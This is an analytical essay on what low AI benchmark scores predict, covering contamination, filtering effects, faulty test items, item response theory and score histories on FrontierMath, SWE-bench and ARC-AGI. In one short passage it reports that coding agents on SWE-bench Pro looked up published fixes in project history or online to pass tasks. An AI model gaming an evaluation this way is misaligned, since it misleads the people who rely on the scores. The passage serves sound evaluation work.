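In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. The training data for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 mostly ended in September 2021, but Codeforces and Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, kept publishing problems. The team could therefore compare problems the models had probably seen with problems they probably hadn't. The team also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub.

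On problems from before the cutoff, the models did better when a problem appeared more often on GitHub. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of appearances raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 4.5% on Codeforces and its odds of giving the right answer by 47.8% on Project Euler. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 2.5% and 27.7%. On problems from after the cutoff, there was no statistically significant link between GitHub appearances and performance for either model.

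The larger effect on Project Euler makes sense because the models had to state the answer, usually a single number, without writing or running a program. That is very hard to do by calculation but easy from memory. Neither model solved any of the 73 Project Euler problems published after the cutoff. That result is compatible with a true solve rate of up to about 4%, though, so it doesn't rule out some ability on new problems.

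Roberts and colleagues also looked for other explanations and found no significant change in the topics or difficulty of the problems after the cutoff. But one of their tests did not support memorisation, since the models were no better at recalling the titles of problems that appeared more often on GitHub. They also acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could affect both a problem's popularity and the models' success. Still, the break at the cutoff is hard to explain without contamination.

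Private problems offer another check. FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, has 48 research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI has access to 28 of them and their solutions, while Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, keeps the other 20 private. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 (31%), against an earlier record of 19%. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't (50%). If training on the shared problems had produced the record, the model should have done better on those than on the private ones.

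Models can also find answers during the test. SWE-bench Pro asks AI agents to fix faults in real software projects, whose programmers have already published the fixes. The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found that agents could search a project's saved history for the fix or download the corrected code from the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, but warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that more capable models may find other ways to cheat.

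CAIS also found that one small model, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 37.4% with one harness and 52.1% with another, a difference far larger than a rise from 1% to 3%.

### Problems that researchers choose because models fail them

Benchmark makers often keep problems partly because existing models fail them, as with ARC-AGI-2. Roberts and colleagues describe a systematic form of this called adversarial filtering, which uses a group of models to split a dataset into easy and hard parts. Such selection can also make the next model score higher even if it is no more capable than the earlier ones.

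Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems. The benchmark's makers run it once, remove the 50 or so problems it solves, and publish the other 950. The model's score on the published set is 0% by construction. But if they run it again, it should solve about 5%, because its earlier failures were partly bad luck. A new model that is no better would also score about 5%, and a chart would show a rise from zero.

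The rebound is smaller when problems differ in difficulty, because those left after filtering are mostly ones the model really can't solve. In the smoothly spread example from the discussion of repeated attempts, the model solves 2% of problems with one attempt. If the benchmark's makers removed every problem it solved on one try, it would score about 1.7% on the rest when retested. Removing every problem it solved in ten tries would lower that score to about 0.7%, so a zero is more trustworthy after more thorough filtering.

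A new model may score higher on the filtered problems than the old model does on a second run, even if the two have the same overall ability. They can have different strengths, and the filter removes only the problems that suited the old model. Benchmark makers can reduce this effect by filtering against several models from different companies. Anyone who suspects the effect can rerun the old model and compare the new one with that score instead of the original zero.

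The LiveCodeBench Pro zeros don't have this problem, because the difficulty levels come from human results. But contest problem writers may have started doing something similar. Zheng and colleagues found that three models did much worse in recent contests than in earlier ones. The rating of o4-mini-high fell from above 2,300 to around 1,900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points within a few rounds and ended at around 1,400, drops that are rare among human contestants.

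One explanation Zheng and colleagues suggest is that problem setters now target current models' weaknesses to stop people from cheating with them. Another is an ordinary change in contest style. Contamination could also have raised the earlier ratings, although the team collected its problems live to prevent this. If setters do target current models, scores on each new set will understate progress, and part of the next generation's improvement will come from having different weaknesses.

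### Faulty problems and the ceiling

Some problems are unsolvable because the benchmark contains errors. A test may reject correct programs, or the answer key may be wrong. These errors lower the highest score a perfect system could get.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that always wrote a correct program, without knowing what the tests expected, would probably score no more than about 84%.

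The audit also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models. The two faults can mask each other's effect on scores, since a model that has memorized the original fix is more likely to write a program that passes a badly designed test. A score above the ceiling could therefore be a sign of contamination.

FrontierMath had even more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, presents a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems and reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all problems in the benchmark. If each of those errors had made the problem unsolvable, no system could have scored above 58%. The actual maximum was probably higher, because a mistake in a problem doesn't always change its answer.

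A low ceiling makes little difference to a forecast of the next few points. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's problems are unsolvable, so scores can't exceed 60%. A logistic curve with that ceiling, fitted to scores of 1% and then 3% a year later, takes 2.0 years to rise from 3% to 20%, compared with 1.9 years if every problem is solvable. The difference is larger at higher scores, and rising from 3% to 50% takes 4.0 years instead of 3.1.

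When scores are very low, a correction to the benchmark can matter more than the ceiling. Before the June update, Epoch AI had found two faulty problems in Tier 4 that caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Two more or fewer solved problems would be a modest change for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 15, but credit for two more would raise a model that had solved one of 48 from 2% to 6%, the same tripling as a rise from 1% to 3%.

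## Whether the unsolved problems are much harder than the solved ones

Even a genuine score of 3% reflects only the problems that a system can already solve. How quickly the score rises from there depends on how hard the other 97% are, and especially on how many are only slightly too hard for the system.

Imagine a benchmark's problems lined up from the easiest for AI systems to the hardest. To keep things simple, suppose that a system solves every problem below its level of ability and none above it. Its solve rate is then the share of problems below that level, and it grows at the rate

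dp/dt = f(θ) × dθ/dt

where p is the solve rate, θ is ability, and f(θ) is the density of problems at that level of difficulty. If ability rises steadily, the second factor is constant, so the score curve traces the benchmark's difficulty distribution. Evenly spread problems produce a straight line. A bell-shaped spread, with few very easy or very hard problems, produces an S-shaped curve. A gap in the line-up produces a plateau.

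### Two benchmarks at 3%

Two invented benchmarks have 1,000 problems each, and a problem's difficulty is the number of years from now until systems solve it. On the smooth benchmark, difficulties form a single bell curve centred at 4.22 years, with a standard deviation of 2.24 years. The split benchmark has 80 easy problems, centred at 0.38 years with a standard deviation of 1.20, and 920 far harder ones, centred at 15 years with a standard deviation of 2.

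| Time | Smooth benchmark | Split benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| One year ago | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Today | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| In one year | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| In two years | 16.1% | 7.3% |
| In three years | 29.3% | 7.9% |
| In five years | 63.6% | 8.0% |
| In ten years | 99.5% | 8.6% |

The smooth benchmark passes 10% after 1.3 years and 20% after 2.3. The split benchmark stalls near 8% and takes about 11 years to reach 10%, but then reaches 20% in less than two more. Results up to today would not be enough to distinguish the two. Two years ago, the best system would have solved three problems on one and two on the other. Even a year from now, if each benchmark had only 100 problems, the best system would have solved about eight on one and six on the other.

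### Measuring difficulty problem by problem

Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, gives every test-taker an ability and every problem, or "item", a difficulty. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is ability and b is difficulty. This is a close relative of the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks, but with a difficulty for each problem. A system one unit above a problem's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a system three units below, about 5%.

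Researchers apply the theory to AI by treating language models as the test-takers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), for example, estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of which model solved which problem. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that this is better than counting failures, because a problem's difficulty should also depend on how capable the models that failed it were. The advantage is largest when different models attempt different problems. If every model attempts every problem, the one-parameter version of the theory ranks the problems in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the spacing between them.

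Like that formula, the equation assumes that one number captures a model's ability. It also assumes that extra ability helps equally on every problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) rejected this second assumption on all eight safety benchmarks it tested, where a safe response counts as a correct answer. Some problems separated weaker models from stronger ones about ten times as sharply as others in the same benchmark. Models also differ in which problems suit them. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) allows for this by placing models and problems on a shared map, where the distance between the two affects the chance of success.

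For a benchmark at 3%, a more serious limitation is that the theory can't estimate the difficulty of a problem that no model has solved. Its difficulty could be slightly or far above the best model's ability, and the data would fit either case. Software will still give a finite estimate, but that estimate comes from the software's built-in assumptions. The 920 hard problems on the split benchmark would therefore look much like the hardest 920 on the smooth one.

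The method is more informative when models have solved a larger share of the problems. *GIM* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 820 benchmark problems and found many above the ability of the strongest model, which got full marks on only about 39% of the 820. This is good evidence that the benchmark can still measure improvement, but weaker evidence about how long the hardest problems will remain unsolved.

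### Data that can tell the two benchmarks apart

Repeated attempts at each problem can show how many problems are just out of reach. Suppose a year's progress is worth three units in the equation, so a system has about a 5% chance of solving a problem one year ahead of it and a 0.25% chance of solving one two years ahead. With 100 attempts per problem, it would solve about 13% of the smooth benchmark at least once, and about 7% of the split one. With 1,000 attempts, it would solve about 22% and 8%.

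Human solving times are useful because they exist even for problems that no AI system has solved. Progress could well stall near 8% if the easiest 80 problems each take an expert an hour and all the others take months, but a stall is less likely if the times rise gradually from an hour to a week. *BRIDGE* (2026) links difficulty estimates from item response theory, which have an arbitrary scale, to human completion times, so that difficulty can be expressed in hours.

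Another option is to build a benchmark that can be made harder. In a podcast from Epoch AI, the engineer Tom Adamczewski described MirrorCode, in which a system must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The best systems had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an unassisted engineer several weeks, but had not finished the largest, at around 100,000 lines. Many tasks he had expected to be hard were already too easy before the benchmark came out. Program size shows how far apart the tasks are, but even Adamczewski, who designed the benchmark, couldn't use it to predict when systems would solve them.

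Difficulty tiers are a rougher substitute, since they usually depend on the makers' judgment. A gradual fall in the solve rate from tier to tier suggests something like the smooth benchmark, while a sharp drop to zero suggests a possible gap. Once scores have stalled, comparing them with those of weaker models also helps. If two models score very differently on other tests but about the same on this one, the benchmark probably has hardly any problems that the stronger model can solve and the weaker one can't. On the split benchmark, for example, the best systems three and five years from now would both score about 8%.

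Experts can also read the failed answers. Nature reported on three research problems from First Proof, a mathematics challenge, that none of four competing AI systems had solved. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician on one of the teams, said that the systems sometimes lacked one critical idea and sometimes had the right approach but didn't get all the details to work. The article also quotes the view that it is "unclear whether the unsolved problems were necessarily harder than the others".

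### Curves fitted to past records

If the score curve traces the difficulty distribution, past benchmarks should show which shapes are common. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and fitted three curves to the best published scores on five benchmarks. One was logistic, one was a straight line, and one was a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling instead of at 50%. He compared them by AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so that lower is better:

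| Benchmark | Record scores | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | **25.9** | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | **43.5** |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | **36.0** |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10 | 35.8 | **34.7** | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 8 | **16.7** | 16.8 | 29.6 |

The logistic curve fit best on two benchmarks, the straight line on two and the Gompertz curve on one, but most of these leads are too small to matter. Analysts usually treat a difference of less than 2 as negligible. By that standard, a straight line fits MATH clearly better than either S-shaped curve, and both S-shaped curves fit GPQA Diamond clearly better than a line. On HumanEval, the Gompertz curve's lead of 2.3 over the line is just large enough to count, but the logistic curve's lead is not. The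 differences for MMLU and GSM8K are all negligible. The S-shaped curves also have four parameters each, which is a lot for seven to ten data points. With the usual correction for small samples, the straight line would be the best fit for MMLU and HumanEval as well. The Gompertz curve for HumanEval also has a ceiling of 104%, which no system can reach.

These fits are a weak guide to benchmarks on which models score 3%. MMLU and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores about 25%, so scores on them did not rise from near zero. The result for MATH at least shows that a contest benchmark need not follow an S-shaped curve.

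An estimated ceiling can also move. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of open models to estimate the highest score developers could typically reach with a given amount of training computation. They fitted an S-shaped curve to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. The limits stayed fairly stable on four of six tests. On the hardest level of MATH, however, newer models kept beating the limit for the same amount of computation, so the apparent ceiling partly reflected the training methods of the time.

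A slowdown in AI and a large share of very hard problems can also both flatten a score curve, so the curve alone can't distinguish them. One proposal for doing so, from an online discussion of such fits, uses the spread of task lengths. Suppose the times people need for a benchmark's tasks have a median of 16 hours, and the logarithms of those times form a bell curve with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of four. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by one standard deviation every 14 months. The score should then rise from 3% to 10% in about 8 months and to 50% in about 26. If the rise takes longer, AI progress has probably slowed.

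The method needs task lengths that come from people, not lengths inferred from the same AI scores. Otherwise, a slowdown and a group of very long tasks can't be told apart. The method's proposer expected only a weak signal from any one benchmark and suggested combining several. At a score of 3%, the signal is even weaker because almost all of the bell curve is still ahead.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation. The top models score about the same in both cases, but in stagnation their scores are still far from the ceiling and may rise again with a new kind of model. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be saturated.

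However, the study's index alone doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected error, and treats the best score so far as the ceiling. For a new benchmark of 1,000 problems with a best score of 3% and a fifth-best of 1%, the index is 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. That counts as "high" saturation, although 970 problems remain unsolved. One reason is that the formula uses the square root of the number of problems, here about 32, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Akhtar and colleagues warn that a cluster of low scores doesn't mean models have mastered the task.

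### What happened on FrontierMath

FrontierMath comes close to a real test of these ideas because it has tiers, results by problem and repeated runs. Tier 4 is research-level, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the original set had 300 problems in the lower tiers and 50 in Tier 4, and only 12 of the 350 were public.

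When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, models solved less than 2% of it. Several mathematicians expected the hardest problems to take a long time. A summary by AI World quotes Terence Tao as predicting that Tier 3 would resist AI for several years, and Igor Pak as saying that some problems might be solved within 5 or 10 years while others might take 50. A benchmark with such a wide range of difficulty would closely resemble the split one.

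It was unclear at first how well the tiers matched how hard the problems were for AI. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that in Epoch AI's tests, OpenAI's o3-mini solved a higher share of Tier 1 than of Tiers 2 and 3, while OpenAI reported very similar scores for Tier 3 and the whole set. Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have used better software or more computation.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) tried to find out in October of that year how many of the unsolved problems existing models could solve with enough attempts. It covered the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, on which the best single run had scored 29%. The researchers ran GPT-5 on all of them 32 times and counted the problems it had solved at least once:

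| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

Each doubling of the runs added about one percentage point less than the doubling before, so Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's score would level off below 50% however often it tried. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none.

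Models in Epoch AI's records have solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. ChatGPT Agent, the only one with web search, solved 14 that no other model had. Epoch AI put the limit at about 70% by adding 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for all the other models. It acknowledged that repeated runs can't distinguish a problem that a model can't solve from one it has a tiny chance of solving. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step solution right half the time needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem once.

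On the repeated-attempts test, GPT-5's results looked more like those of the split benchmark than the smooth one. But a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 50% on these tiers, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That is slightly more in one run than Epoch AI expected from GPT-5 with unlimited runs. One likely reason is that a model tends to repeat the same wrong approach, so extra attempts are a poor guide to what a more capable successor can solve.

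Some of the problems that seemed out of reach were also faulty. The estimate allowed for errors in 10% of problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June 2026 update corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. Errors that stop a system from getting credit make a benchmark appear to have more very hard problems than it does.

Progress on Tier 4 was much faster. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI released it in July 2025, and by then all models together had solved only three problems, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI. Later records were:

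| System | Tier 4 score | Version of the set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The correction, which repaired 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, explains part of the jump from 38% to 83%, but it can't account for all of it. Astra's September 2026 score, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, is consistent with 40 correct answers out of the 41 remaining private problems. Even if all seven removed problems counted as failures, Astra would have solved 83% of the original 48.

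The number of problems that any model had ever solved also turned out to be a poor guide to how many AI could eventually solve. That total was nine of 48 (19%) when GPT-5 Pro set its record, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 on its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that no AI had solved four of those before, so most of its six-problem gain over the previous record came from newly solved problems rather than greater reliability on old ones. The total stood at 20 of 48 after GPT-5.4 Pro, and Astra later solved the last unsolved problem in the corrected set.

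This doesn't make Epoch AI's estimate wrong, since it concerned the models of October 2025 and a different set of tiers. But a limit for existing models is a much better guide to the minimum their successors can do than to the maximum. Although experts had chosen them for their difficulty, the Tier 4 problems that no model could solve in 2025 were evidently nowhere near a decade of progress away from the others.

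Some problems were also easier for AI than their authors intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about, which let the model skip much of the work. Earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts on the last problem, but its author, Jay Pantone, said Astra's solution was fairly close to his own.

Astra's next test shows that a large gap in difficulty can still exist. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. If the 41 private Tier 4 problems and these 68 formed a single benchmark, Astra would score about 39%, and scores would have climbed from a few percent in little more than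 a year. Nearly all the remaining problems would be ones that no human had solved either, so there would be no human solving times to help estimate how far AI systems are from solving them.

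## What happened to benchmarks that started near zero

People remember FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 partly because scores on them rose quickly from a few percent. To avoid selecting for such rises, the table below covers benchmarks whose best published score was at most about 5% when they appeared, whether or not it rose later. "By" before a date means a score may have reached the mark earlier, and a dash means no score recorded here has reached it.

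| Benchmark | First best score | Reached 10% | Reached 20% | Reached 50% | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (language models) | 0%, 2020 | by late 2024 | by late 2024 | by December 2024 | 98.5%, 2026 |
| APPS, competition level (one attempt) | 0.00%, May 2021 | 2023 | by November 2024 | — | 34.8%, November 2024 |
| SWE-bench | 1.96%, October 2023 | March 2024 | August 2024 | by July 2025 (Verified) | 93.9%, 2026 (Verified) |
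| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | under 2%, November 2024 | by October 2025 | by October 2025 | 2026 | at least 50%, 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5%, April 2025 | by December 2025 | by December 2025 | by February 2026 | 95.8%, November 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 0.0%, June 2025 | by early 2026 | by early 2026 | — | 33% or 5.9%, depending on the quarter |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | late 2025 | early 2026 | mid-2026 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
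| ARC-AGI-3 (standard conditions) | 0.37%, March 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | 3%, June 2026 | — | — | — | 3%, June 2026 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 3%, 2026 | — | — | — | 3%, 2026 |

All eight benchmarks that appeared before June 2026 later reached 20%. The evidence is weak for two of them, because LiveCodeBench Pro reached 20% on a single set of 15 problems and the last APPS figure comes from an unreliable leaderboard. Even if the eight were independent draws from all low-scoring benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for the share that reach 20% would extend down to about 63%. They aren't independent, because three are from the ARC-AGI series and two are from FrontierMath. Counting them as five families lowers the bound to about 48%.

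Scores have also risen faster on newer benchmarks. They took more than four years to reach 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and about three years on APPS, but ten months on SWE-bench and four months on ARC-AGI-3.

A 5% cut-off excludes some benchmarks that started slightly higher. MATH began at 6.9%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions in more than 100 subjects, the strongest models already scored about 9% around its release in January 2025. A year later the record was 38.3%, held by Gemini 3 Pro, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). Including these two benchmarks would strengthen the impression that low scores rise.

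The count also omits the Remote Labor Index (freelance jobs), ZeroBench (visual puzzles) and the dungeon game NetHack in the BALROG suite, all known for very low early scores. Including them might lower the share of benchmarks that reached 20%.

### SWE-bench

SWE-bench contains 2,294 issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from 12 open-source Python projects. A system reads an issue and the project's code, then writes a change to resolve the issue. It gets credit only if the project's own tests all pass, including at least one that failed before the developers fixed the issue.

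The projects in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) average 438,000 lines of code, far too much for models at the time to read at once. The researchers therefore used a keyword search to choose which files to show the model. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues, or about 45.

Much of the difficulty lay in finding the right files. In almost half of the cases, the search found none of the files that needed changing. When the team gave Claude 2 the right files, its score rose to 4.8%, and when they also hid most of the irrelevant code in those files, it rose to 5.9%, triple its original score. The team described their set-up as the simplest possible baseline and encouraged others to try agents, which can explore a project and use tools.

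The models also often solved different issues. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 110 issues and a smaller model, SWE-Llama 13b, resolved 91, but Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama did. Together they resolved about 163, or 7% of the benchmark. A forecaster in October 2023 therefore had two good reasons to expect more than they would have from the headline score alone.

Scores jumped five months later, when Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) announced that the company's agent, Devin, had resolved 79 of 570 randomly chosen issues, or 13.86%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 17%. Devin had up to 45 minutes to look through the project, edit files, run the code and read the error messages. Of its successes, 72% took more than ten minutes, so the chance to correct its own mistakes probably helped. Cognition acknowledges that the earlier scores aren't strictly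 comparable, because those models didn't have access to the whole project.

An open-source program called SWE-agent reached 12.47% with GPT-4 in the same month, according to the benchmark's official site, SWE-bench. GPT-4-turbo with the keyword search had scored only 1.31%, so the better software multiplied the score by almost ten. By comparison, keeping the search but moving from Claude 2 to the newer Claude 3 Opus nearly doubled the score, from 1.97% to 3.79%.

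Smaller gains followed as companies refined their agents. Silverstream AI's record of the home page of Cosine, a London start-up, lists Amazon's agent at 13.82%, AppMap's at 14.6%, AutoCodeRover at 18.83% and Factory's at 19.27%. In August 2024, Cosine claimed 30.08% for its own system, Genie. *Agentic Coding Strides Forward* describes Genie as a version of GPT-4o that was trained further and accepts longer inputs. Cosine's *Technical Report* attributes Genie's performance to training data that captured how engineers find information and make decisions step by step.

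That same month, OpenAI and the benchmark's makers introduced SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the original issues, with three reviewing each. OpenAI discarded an issue if any of the three found it seriously unclear or unfairly tested, which removed 68.3% of them. One test, for example, required a warning in exact words that the issue never mentioned. The new set contains 500 of the remaining issues.

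With the same agent software, GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, so joining the two series would be misleading. Solve rates rose within each level of difficulty, which suggests that OpenAI had mostly removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. The change of benchmark raised GPT-4o's score by 0.96 in log-odds. If the same shift applied at higher scores, 65% on Verified would correspond to about 42% on the full benchmark, and a system would need about 72% on Verified to match 50% on the full benchmark.

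By July 2025, mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line program, had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified. A year earlier, changing only the software around GPT-4 had raised its score from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 issues. The newer models evidently depended much less on the software around them.

Scores also varied widely between systems. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard by 18 September 2025, with a top score of 76.8% and a median of 46.6%. On the Lite leaderboard, the best of the 79 entries scored 60.3%, but about half scored below 32%. A company choosing a system at random would have done much worse than the record scores implied.

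Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists nine results that Anthropic reported for its own models, from 22.0% to 81.42%. The early steps added 9 to 16 points each and the later ones 0.52 to 3.7, which looks like progress nearing a ceiling. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 80.8% for its successor in February 2026, but Opus 4.7 then scored 87.6% in April.

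A logistic curve would have predicted this slowdown fairly well. Log-odds on Verified rose by 2.14 between GPT-4o's score in August 2024 and Opus 4.5's in November 2025. Extending the same rate to April 2026 gives about 89%, close to the actual 87.6%. Anyone who took the flat months in between as the end of the rise would still have been wrong.

The newest scores are harder to trust. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Mythos at 93.9%, but the benchmark's faulty tests probably limit uncontaminated scores to about 84%. Some of the most recent gains may therefore come from contamination.

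### ARC-AGI-1

By contrast, language models made almost no progress for years on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Over those four years, language models improved enormously at writing, programming and answering questions. On a set of 100 puzzles, a score of 5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%.

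The history of AI on these puzzles also includes programs other than language models. Contests in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 used a private set of 100 puzzles, and entrants could write programs specially for them. Chollet thinks about half the tasks were vulnerable to brute-force search, so GPT-3's low score did not mean that computers in general were unable to solve them.

Scores began to rise in the second half of 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, scored up to 32%, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. The researcher Jeremy Berman reached 53% by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a code interpreter and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates.

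In December, ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within the $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Kowatek adds that more computation could not have brought earlier generations of models to this level. That may be true of o3's score, but Berman's result makes it doubtful for a large part of the rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, but with suitable software it got more than half of the puzzles right. The long flat line probably reflected the practice of asking models for an answer directly, as well as their limits.

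There are two other reasons to be cautious about the size of the jump. OpenAI had trained the preview on the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize provides those 400 puzzles for that purpose, but training on them gives a model an advantage over one that hasn't been trained on them. ARC Prize also later reported that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, so the December scores were not for a product people could buy.

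Benchmarks in other areas of AI had already shown similar histories. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) distinguishes benchmarks where scores grow continuously, level off, or stagnate before a sudden burst. Someone who saw ARC-AGI-1 at 5% in the spring of 2024 could not tell from the scores whether progress had leveled off or was stagnating before a burst.

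### What two early scores would have predicted

The next table compares straight-line and logistic forecasts from the early scores on both benchmarks with the actual results about five to seven months after the second score.

| Benchmark and target date | Scores used | Straight line | Logistic | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, August 2024 | 1.96% (October 2023) and Devin's 13.86% (March 2024) | 25% | 55% | 30.08% |
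| SWE-bench, August 2024 | 1.96% (October 2023) and Claude 3 Opus's 3.79% (March 2024) | 6% | 7% | 30.08% |
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | 0% (2020) and 5% (May 2024) | 6% | 7% | 75.7% |

For SWE-bench, the choice of the second score matters more than the choice of curve. Devin held the record, but it used a new kind of software. Claude 3 Opus had a much lower score, but the researchers tested it in the same way as Claude 2. A forecaster in the spring of 2024 could have defended using either score. With Devin's score, the straight-line forecast is 5 points too low and the logistic forecast is 25 points too high. With Claude 3 Opus's score, both forecasts are more than 20 points too low.

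The logistic curve does badly after Devin because the move from keyword search to an agent was a one-time gain, and later improvements to agents were smaller.

On ARC-AGI-1, the logistic forecast has to replace GPT-3's zero with half a puzzle out of 100. The straight-line and logistic forecasts both fall about 70 points short of o3's 75.7%. The straight line would not have reached that score until about 2080, and the logistic curve would have reached it in 2031. A forecast from the first two scores above zero, 5% and 32%, would have risen much faster, but it would have given little advance warning because the 32% arrived only shortly before o3.

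Extrapolating from low scores sometimes works. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the record rose from about 5% to 13% in roughly three months, and a logistic curve through those scores gives about 30% after another three months. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% at about that time.

### Jumps past several marks at once

If scores followed a logistic curve, the rise from 10% to 20% would take about 0.63 times as long as the rise from 3% to 10%. If they rose in a straight line, it would take about 1.43 times as long. In principle, comparing the two durations across many benchmarks could show which pattern is more realistic.

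Published records often skip either the range from 3% to 10% or the range from 10% to 20%. On SWE-bench, the record jumped from 1.96% to 13.86%, skipping the first range, and then took about five months to reach 20%. On ARC-AGI-3, it jumped from 7.8% to 30.2%, skipping the second. The measured time to cross each range therefore depends heavily on when companies publish new systems.

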